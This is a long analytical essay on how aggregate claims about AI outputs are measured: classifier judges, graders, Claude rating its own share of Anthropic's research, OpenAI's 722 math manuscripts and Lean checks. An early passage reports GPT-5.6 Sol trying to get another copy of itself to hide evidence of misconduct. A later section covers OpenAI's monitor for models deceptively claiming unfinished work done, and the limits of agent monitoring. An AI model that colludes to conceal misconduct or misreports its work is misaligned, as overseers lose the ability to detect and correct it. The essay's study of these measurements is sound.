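The engineers who reread SWE-bench Pro saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they had reason to expect a fault in each one. "Not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks. That could mean the filter was excellent or that the reviewers were primed to find faults, and the audit can't show which because it included no sound tasks for comparison. METR's study used human-written patches for comparison, which revealed that its reviewers rejected 32% of good work. Mixing 100 random unflagged tasks into the engineers' pile, without telling them which was which, would have tested both the reviewers for bias and the filter for misses.

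Language models did part of the reading in most of these studies, and they share weaknesses with the models that produced the work. A model that misses an edge case when writing a patch may well also miss that the tests don't cover it. This may partly explain why the agents reported too little testing less than half as often as the engineers did. When people check each fault that a model flags, they remove false alarms but don't find the faults it missed, so the total is a minimum. Reading a random sample of what the model passed would reveal missed faults, but for FrontierMath that would take a specialist several hours per problem.

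Another weakness of logs is that the agent being judged produces much of the record. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer detected incidents, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Outside testers could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

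## Measurements of deployed systems whose outputs are private or too many

The maintainers in METR's study could reread the models' patches. But people paste medical results, contracts and family quarrels into chatbots, and in some of the largest studies of chatbot use, researchers are not allowed to read any messages. The rates those studies publish come entirely from automated judges.

### Counting without reading

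OpenAI's 2025 study of its own users follows the usual procedure. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, worked in five steps:

1. They drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025.
2. A program removed personal details from the messages.
3. Five language-model classifiers sorted the messages, for example into work and non-work.
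4. The researchers ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment, which returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.
5. To check the classifiers, they used a public collection of conversations that people could read.

These details come from a summary by the United Nations University and an unsigned summary on Grounding Page. The main finding on topics was that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up a fairly small share.

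With 1.1 million conversations, the sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the classifiers. The researchers could not take the obvious next step of reading 500 of the sampled conversations to correct for the classifiers' errors.

### Validation on other people's conversations

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the public collection, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts, and gathered a million conversations. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), these date from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, and most involve GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. The validation data therefore end about when OpenAI's sample begins. WildChat's users also knew that strangers might read what they typed, so they probably left out the kind of private matters that keep researchers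 from reading ordinary conversations. Error rates measured on WildChat may not apply to ChatGPT's traffic a year later.

The Thoughtful Technologist post *How People Use ChatGPT* objects that OpenAI checked its classifier on only 149 WildChat conversations and that the people who labelled them often disagreed. A sample that size can show whether a classifier handles common categories reasonably well, but a category with 5% of conversations would have only seven or eight examples. A classifier that got seven out of seven right could still be missing a third of that category.

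Outside researchers had the advantage of being able to read the conversations they studied. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's study, covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One researcher labelled about 50 from each country without seeing the classifiers' labels, which left 194 after the team dropped the ambiguous ones. The classifiers' most common error was labelling a personal conversation as work, which happened 15 times. That inflates the work share by about eight percentage points, give or take four, before subtracting any errors in the other direction. If OpenAI's classifier made the same error, its study understated how much of ChatGPT's use is personal.

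Chatterji and colleagues also measured the quality of interactions, which is harder to classify than their purpose. *WildFeedback* (2024), for example, used a GPT model to detect signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat users' messages, and compared the results with people's labels. For dissatisfaction, the model agreed with people nearly as well as two people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.54). Of the cases it flagged, 83% were right (its precision), but it flagged only 48% of the real cases (its recall).

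Those two figures determine how far off the total is:

flagged share = true share × recall / precision

For dissatisfaction, recall was 48% and precision was 83%. Dividing recall by precision gives 0.58, so the model's count would be only 58% of the human count. For satisfaction, precision and recall were both about 73%, so the model's total was almost exactly right even though more than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

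### Clio and its successors

*Clio* (2024) introduced the system that OpenAI modelled its procedure on. Anthropic built it to find patterns in conversations with Claude without choosing the categories in advance. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's results, describes its stages. A model summarises what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries, describes each group, and drops groups with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for instance) or users. Finally, a model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5.

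The minimum group size protects individuals, but it can also hide rare failures. If Clio analysed a million conversations, a problem that occurred less than once in 20,000 would be too rare to form its own group. It would either be left out of the results or fall into a broader group whose description might not mention it.

Several privacy stages protect little better than one if they all make the same mistakes. *Clio* says that failures might be correlated across stages, and describes regular audits as the safeguard. Anthropic also planned to keep moving Clio to its newest models. That may improve accuracy, but it makes trends harder to interpret, because a change in the totals could come from the users or from the new model.

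Anthropic's later reports use Claude to estimate outcomes as well as topics. Anthropic's *Economic Research* lists measures such as how complex a task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether Claude succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, one report drew on a million Claude.ai conversations and a million transcripts from business customers and developers, all from November 2025. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, and Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of productivity gains after counting failures.

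The decline with task length is believable, since tests with independent checks show it too. The success rates are less certain, because a transcript rarely shows whether the code still worked the next day or the client accepted the report. Long tasks probably have more undetected failures than short ones. If so, the real decline is steeper than the measured one, and the halved forecast is still too high.

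### Factual errors in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI tested GPT-5's factual accuracy by having an automated grader check answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reported that 9.6% of claims by gpt-5-main, the faster model, were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, a 26% drop. The share of responses with a major error was 11.6% for gpt-5-main and 20.6% for GPT-4o. The drop in incorrect claims from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was larger, at 65%.

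Part of the second drop came from the newer model making fewer claims, which gave each response fewer chances to include an error. Its responses contained about 16% fewer claims than GPT-4o's overall, and 5.9 correct claims on average compared with 6.8.

The grader's 25% disagreement with people is larger than any of these error rates, but that alone does not invalidate the comparison. If the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, the comparison will usually understate the improvement. For example, if the grader wrongly flags 2% of correct claims and catches 80% of incorrect ones, the flagged rates of 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking would correspond to true rates of 13.7% and 3.2%, a drop of 77% instead of 65%.

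The 75% figure is also hard to reconcile with the reported rates. The grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims, so in an ordinary sample, claims that it flagged and people accepted could make up at most 12.9 points of the 25-point disagreement. The other 12 points would have to be errors that people caught and the grader missed. Yet OpenAI found that the grader caught more errors than people did. The validation sample probably contained far more incorrect claims than normal traffic, so the 75% doesn't describe how the grader performs on normal traffic.

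A difference in how the grader treats the two models would be more serious. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to catch. If the grader caught 90% of GPT-4o's errors but only 67% of gpt-5-main's, and never marked a correct output as wrong, it would show a 26% improvement even if the two models had the same true error rate. Fiedler found a gap of about that size in how one judge treated two models' correct biology answers, so the 26% improvement is uncertain. For the 65% improvement to disappear, the grader's detection rate would have to fall from 90% to 32%, which is much less likely.

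A separate test supports the larger improvement. OpenAI used o3 to grade answers to questions from two public benchmarks, and gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Any bias in the grader toward its own answers would have favoured o3.

Percentage reductions can also come from prompts that were not meant to represent ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI updated how ChatGPT handles users in distress, and its *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* claimed 65% to 80% fewer inadequate responses. The new tests published with it used cases that earlier models had handled badly, and OpenAI warned that the error rates on these tests did not represent average traffic. Choosing such cases can exaggerate progress. If a model fails each of 100 prompts half the time, and testers keep the 50 it failed on the first attempt, the same model will pass about 25 of them on a second attempt.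 A fair comparison needs new responses from both models on the selected cases.

### Deception in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI also measured how often its models deceived users in conversations representative of real traffic. An answer counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming to have finished a task it hadn't. An automated monitor read the reasoning each model wrote before answering and flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

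The monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. That precision cannot be assumed to hold for live traffic. If half of the internal set was deceptive, these figures imply that the monitor flagged about 20% of the honest conversations. In the live sample it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about 2%. Either the share of deceptive conversations in the internal set was far from half, or its honest conversations were unusually hard to classify.

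If the monitor's 84% recall held in live traffic and its false-alarm rate was the same for both models, the true rate of deception was between 3.3% and 5.7% for o3 and between zero and 2.5% for gpt-5-thinking. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, but o3's was clearly higher. If the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 84% of o3's deception, the two models would be equally deceptive only if it caught 37% of gpt-5-thinking's.

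That could happen if the newer model's reasoning revealed less. OpenAI addressed this in April 2026 by adding tests of how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning. On average gpt-5-thinking was easier to monitor than o3, although the monitor was gpt-5-thinking itself. Neither result covers deception that leaves no trace in the written reasoning.

The improvement was larger in tests designed to provoke deception. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%. These are reductions of 90% and 82%, compared with 56% in live traffic. OpenAI had trained the model on tasks with missing images and broken tools, so some of the gain may be limited to those situations.

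### Claude's rating of its own share of research

Some work is open to the people who would check it, but there is too much of it to check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

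Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

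凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how people did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI use. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

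A rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be sampling error. If the same model rated both months, the low February figure also suggests that it doesn't credit Claude with everything. But most of the work in August was at AL3, just below the threshold, and it may have been further below in February. If the rater wrongly promoted one AL3 task in ten, that would inflate the August figure by six or seven points. The task list also came from July. If Anthropic applied it to February, it left out any work that people had stopped doing in between, which might well be work that AI now does for them.

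Anthropic's staff could check this rating, because they do or supervise the work. Rating all 378 detailed categories without seeing Claude's verdicts would take them 126 hours at 20 minutes per category.

The closest outside check concerns the speed of progress, not the 26%. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

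In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Similarly, even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive, since the remaining tasks may hold up the rest.

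Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors the agents that do this work. In August its online monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and sent the 50 most serious to people. People therefore read at most about one transcript in a million, and only the most alarming ones, so those transcripts can't be used to estimate an error rate for the rest.

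The blocking rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions the monitor allowed. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen allowed decisions and found no dangerous actions, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the share that were dangerous, or up to a million a month.

### Answers that journalists read

Researchers avoid the privacy problem when they ask the questions themselves. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages on questions about the news. Professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

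They found a significant problem in 45% of answers. DW, one of the participating broadcasters, reported that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. Including minor problems, 81% of answers had at least one problem, according to Pew Research Center's *Study*.

The 20% is close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o responses in which OpenAI's grader found a major incorrect claim. This is probably a coincidence, because the 20% covers four assistants answering news questions and the 20.6% covers one model answering ordinary prompts. The 45% is much higher than OpenAI's figures mainly because the journalists also counted faults such as poor sourcing, which OpenAI's factual check did not cover.

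Both kinds of measurement do show that assistants improved. EBU compared an earlier BBC test with the BBC's part of the new one, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. In the later round, about half of Gemini's answers had a significant problem, compared with about a third for each of the other assistants.

The margin of error on these percentages is also wider than it would be for 3,000 independent answers. Each broadcaster evaluated about 136 answers on average, and some newsrooms may be stricter than others. Even a correlation of 0.05 between ratings from the same broadcaster would widen the margin from about two points to about five. The study's larger limitation is that journalists wrote the questions, so it measures how assistants handle those questions, not how often users get bad answers about the news.

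Users' reactions are a poor substitute for either method. In a Pew survey, about half of American adults who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see news there they think is inaccurate, and a third said they generally find it hard to tell what is true. A classifier that looks for dissatisfied replies will miss the errors users don't notice.

An operator could combine the two approaches by running its automated grader on the answers that journalists have already evaluated. This would show how often the grader misses errors that professionals catch, at least on news. The operator would still have to assume that the grader misses errors at the same rate in private conversations. To test that assumption, it could ask a random sample of users to let people read one of their conversations, although users who agree may have less sensitive conversations than those who refuse.

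## Case reports: proofs and code published before anyone had read them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many before anyone independent had checked them, and withdrew three the next day. Anyone can read a proof posted online, but few people can judge a research proof, and checking one can take them days.

### The release

An unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model produced the manuscripts during an internal evaluation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most of the results. The exceptions included a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The blog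 post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line of the prompt telling the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". That instruction may keep a model from giving up too early, but it also discourages it from reporting failure.

OpenAI then published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families, about two per family. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so 722 is not the number of problems solved.

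Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes, including repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and one updated citation. Infobae's overview of 29 November, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), still counts three withdrawals.

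Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's overview, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its internal audit found the problems. If so, the audit was still under way when the company published, and OpenAI would have caught at least this error by waiting a day or two.

Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, or 2.4% including revisions. These figures are not error rates, because they count only faults that somebody noticed and leave out any in manuscripts nobody has read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones.

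### What the 42% is a share of

According to the repository, about 42% of the "main results" have a proof in Lean. This is more likely a share of the 372 families than of the manuscripts, because each family is built around a main result. That gives about 156 main results with a Lean proof and 216 without one, whereas 42% of the manuscripts would be about 300. The share of manuscripts with a Lean proof could be quite different.

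Other figures don't settle the question. Fakti repeats a company representative's statement to Retraction Watch that about half of the results appeared without full verification. If 42% were verified, that share would be 58%, though the representative may have been rounding or counting something else. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and one checked in Lean. One in seven would be unremarkable if the true share were 42%, but one in 30 would mean that Lean proofs are much rarer in number theory than in the release as a whole.

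The results with Lean proofs are also not a random sample of the main results. Lean can't accept a proof of a false statement, so if the formal statements are faithful, any false results must be among those without a Lean proof. Suppose the model solved 335 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but false proof for 1% of the other 3,665. OpenAI would then have 372 results, of which 37, or 10%, would be false. All 37 would be among the 216 without a Lean proof, so 17% of those would be false.

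These numbers are invented, and OpenAI presumably screened out some false results before publishing. But the example shows how a model that rarely writes a convincing false proof can still produce a collection containing many false proofs. The model attempted thousands of problems it couldn't solve, and each was another chance to write a false proof. The three withdrawn manuscripts fit this pattern, since thezvi reports that they belonged to a group without Lean proofs.

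### What a Lean check covers

Lean's small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms or from theorems already proved. A user can leave a gap by writing "sorry" where a step should be, or can add a new axiom, but Lean reports both. If a proof contains neither, the formal statement follows from Lean's standard axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how well, and nobody has to read the proof to confirm this.

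Someone still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist and any claim about all of them is therefore true. Lean's conventions cause subtler errors. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that contains a subtraction can mean something different in Lean than on paper.

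OpenAI published ten results in August, each with a Lean proof, and a checker had twelve statements to compare. The October release has about 156, if each main result has one statement. Comparing those at an hour each would take about four weeks of work, but it needs many specialists because no one person knows all the fields involved.

Even when the Lean statement matches the written one, the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT an argument for this that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression is 1. ChatGPT returned a proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted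 it. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

OpenAI's best-known proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. The AI agents worked for about 88 hours on the result and another 17 on the Lean version, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, described the problem as "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed analysis.

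One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the terms in the Lean version shrink faster, which requires the extra derivative. The Lean version of a second estimate, for pressure, contains a quantity that is absent from the paper's version, and the two are hard to compare.

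Bastounis and colleagues do not say the paper is wrong. The formal proof works with the weaker lemma, so the extra derivative did no harm there. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If OpenAI claims only that the theorem is true, the Lean proof is enough once people have checked its statement, but if it claims that the paper is correct, someone has to read the paper. The difference is practical because mathematicians often borrow a lemma from a paper without caring about its main theorem. Anyone who borrows the stronger version of this paper's lemma is relying on an argument that Lean has not checked.

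Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. This worst-case result leaves open whether a typical paper is hard to translate, and their experience suggests that machines can help with the checking. When they asked GPT-6 Astra whether the lemma and its Lean version differed, it found the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes. Running this check on every lemma in a paper would give specialists a list of suspected mismatches to examine, though any that the model missed would stay hidden.

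A proof can also be correct and match its paper without supporting the announcement. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It gave the 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Criticism of the secrecy led the committee to publish the pages after about a month. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims, and its assessments of two supplementary parts are highly incomplete.

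The post is hostile to the whole release, but one of its objections is specific enough for any particle physicist to check. OpenAI described one part of the release as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. According to the post, the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. If that is right, OpenAI's description is false even if every step in the Lean proof is valid.

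### Correct answers to questions that were not open

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others, The Decoder reported. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of problems for others to solve. OpenAI's announcement failed, although the solutions themselves were apparently correct.

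Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected at once. "Open" on his site means that he doesn't know of a solution, according to a copy of the article on SoylentNews. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) described the model as having scraped the answers off the internet.

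Ten Lean proofs would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the criterion. A Lean proof can show that a solution is correct, but only a literature search can establish that the problem had not been solved before. The model was useful for such searches, which the mathematician Terence Tao regards as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

In a similar but smaller case in August, OpenAI's first press release said that its ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who studied the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. All ten results had Lean proofs, but a Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new. A reader would have to check the October manuscripts for novelty one family at a time, which is hardest where a field uses several names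 for the same thing.

### How one error reached three manuscripts

Errors spread when manuscripts depend on one another. Suppose 100 manuscripts each rely on one of ten lemmas, with ten manuscripts per lemma, and each lemma has a 5% chance of being false. On average five manuscripts fail, the same as if each had a separate 5% risk. But because the lemmas are shared, there is about a 60% chance that no manuscripts fail and a 40% chance that ten or more do. If the risks were separate, the chance of ten or more failing would be only about 3%.

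The risk of error also grows when manuscripts rely on one another. If a manuscript's own argument has a 3% chance of containing a fatal error, and it relies on four earlier manuscripts with the same risk, there is a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵) that at least one of the five is wrong. A referee who reads only the last manuscript would check for about a fifth of that risk. To get an accurate error rate, readers therefore have to check each sampled manuscript together with any unchecked results it uses, which takes longer.

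A complete Lean proof removes this problem because it has to include every result it relies on, down to the axioms. A false lemma can't enter the proof unless someone adds it as an assumption, and anyone can look up the assumptions.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had affected several manuscripts, and told Retraction Watch he suspected there were more to find. The quickest way to find the damaging ones is to start with the lemmas that most manuscripts depend on. That search would not give an error rate for the whole set, since widely used lemmas may be more or less reliable than the rest.

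### The argument over releasing everything at once

OpenAI argues that results are more useful in public than on a company's servers, because mathematicians can start building on them and anyone can report errors. The company records corrections as new versions, keeps the old ones public, and has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people can study the results. It described the manuscripts as raw research data at different stages of verification and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

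Some mathematicians were thrilled. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the result on the zeta function would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Michael Douglas of Harvard called the result the start of a new era and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. Their excitement is reasonable if the proofs hold, but it isn't evidence that they do, since Kontorovich was judging the statement and not checking the proof as a referee would.

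Critics mostly object that other people have to do the checking. If an expert needs a week for each of the 216 unchecked main results, which is probably a generous assumption, OpenAI has left them more than four years of full-time reading. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, roughly 40 pages long, overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

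Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him and could not follow it. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), which summarises her article, adds that he would have rejected the manuscript at once as a journal referee. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence either way, because nobody has measured how often Sol rejects correct proofs of surprising theorems. A model that doubted every surprising claim would usually be right, but it would also reject the true ones.

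The independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, took a position between the two sides. It had asked AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, provide Lean proofs where possible, and not turn results into marketing. OpenAI consulted the group and published summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but Sutherland considers this unverified until outsiders can use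 the model.

Engadget also wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but the group said that taking part was not a validation and that publication was the first step in human understanding of the results.

Townsend suggested first publishing the results that had Lean proofs. That would have spared readers the part of the release most likely to be wrong, and the only downside for OpenAI would have been a delay. But some fields are much harder to express in Lean than others, so a correct proof in one of the harder fields might wait a long time. The quarrel over Yang–Mills shows that holding work back also causes resentment, particularly when the company has already announced the result. Critics there objected that outsiders could not examine a claim everyone had heard. A company could avoid both complaints by not announcing a result until it can release the proof, and by reporting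 checked and unchecked results as separate totals.

### What OpenAI could have claimed

The First Proof test shows how much easier results are to interpret when the set of problems is small and fixed. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten research problems and allowed a week for solutions. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts. Scientific American reported that results from several teams were mixed (*AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

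OpenAI did not choose the First Proof problems, and everyone knew there were ten. Specialists could read every attempt, so nobody had to infer anything about unread work. But results on ten problems are weak evidence about performance on others. If a model had solved seven, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 35% to 93%, and even that interval assumes the ten were drawn at random from a larger set of research problems, which they weren't.

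The October release contains 372 results, which OpenAI chose from about 4,000 attempts without publishing the failures. That is about 9% of the attempts, but the model's actual success rate could be higher or lower, because some of the 372 may be false and OpenAI may have left out correct answers to problems it considered minor.

Without further reading, OpenAI could claim that about 156 formal statements have proofs, which anyone can confirm by running Lean. It could not give an error rate for the other 216 main results, because nobody had read a random sample of them. Buzzard's 30 manuscripts were not a random sample because he picked those in his own field, and he looked at whether they were relevant without refereeing them.

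Suppose OpenAI had drawn 30 of the 216 at random and sent each to a specialist. The table shows what it could then have claimed, depending on how many of the 30 had a fatal error, meaning one that nobody could repair without changing the main claim. The bounds are one-sided 95% limits, and the last column assumes that the 156 results with Lean proofs contain no fatal errors.

| Fatal errors in 30 readings | Upper limit, main results without Lean proofs | Upper limit, all 372 main results |
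|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 13.9% |

If the readers had found no fatal errors, the 9.5% upper bound follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three, and it corresponds to about 20 false results out of 216. Even with a bound that loose, the 30 weeks of expert work would have been informative. In the invented example above, where 17% of the unchecked results were false, 30 readings would have missed them all less than 1% of the time. If only 2% were false, 30 readings would miss them all more than half the time.

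Specialists also miss errors. If each has only an 80% chance of noticing a fatal error, the limit from 30 clean reports is about 12%. They will also give up on some manuscripts, as Lee's colleague did. OpenAI could not drop those or replace them with more readable ones, since a proof may well be unreadable because it is wrong. If specialists gave up on three of the 30 and the rest were sound, it would be safest to use the last row of the table and report a limit of 24%.

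The sample should be drawn from main results, not manuscripts, because otherwise a family with six manuscripts would have six chances of selection. OpenAI would also have to publish the list of 30 before anyone read them, so that nobody could swap an embarrassing manuscript for a better one.

### Half a million lines of translated code

Programmers face the same shortage of readers. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in July 2026 covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, reading them would take about 1,340 hours, or about 15 people working eight hours a day for all 11 days. Confidence in the new version therefore has to come mainly from automatic checks.

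Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, provides one of these checks itself. It rejects code that could misuse memory in certain ways, such as reading data the program has already discarded. Like Lean, it examines every line, except that programmers can mark sections as "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. But its guarantee is much narrower than Lean's, because a program that handles memory correctly can still return the wrong answer.

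The test suite checks the answers only in the cases somebody thought to test. A port allows a stronger check than new code does, because the old program supplies an expected answer for any input. Developers could run both versions on a million randomly chosen scripts from real users. If the outputs never differed, they could say with 95% confidence that the versions disagree on at most about three in a million such scripts.

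Even comparing the two versions' output won't reveal a bug they share. Identical output also doesn't mean equal speed or memory use, or that the port will run for weeks without crashing. Other people's software may rely on quirks of the old version that no test covers, and some faults appear only when two operations happen in an unusual order, or on an operating system that the developers didn't try.

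METR's maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed their tests, after the correction for strictness, but that figure doesn't carry over to a port. The patches solved problems described in a paragraph or two, whereas the old code specifies in detail what a port should do. The maintainers did read each patch, though, and their complaints about verbose code and broken conventions would also apply to a port that nobody had read. Such faults make code harder to understand and change, but they don't make tests fail.

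Faults that users find after a port show what the tests missed, but the number of bug reports depends on how many people have upgraded and which features they use. Reviewers could estimate how much of the new code is faulty by comparing 300 randomly chosen functions with their originals. If all 300 matched, at most about 1% of functions would have a fault that a reviewer can see, which could still be 200 functions in a program of 20,000.

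## Incentives: who does the counting and what they gain

Whoever makes an aggregate claim about AI outputs usually knows things that readers don't. A developer knows how many outputs its system produced, which judges it tried and which sample people read, and it often benefits from a high figure. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how often its model had failed until the company disclosed that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. A developer may even supply the judge, as Anthropic did when Claude rated how much of the company's research Claude leads.

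Readers can't easily check the claim. Reading 500 answers takes 25 hours, and developers usually don't release them. A developer can exploit this without lying by running several honest measurements and publishing the one it likes best.

### Choosing the judge after seeing the scores

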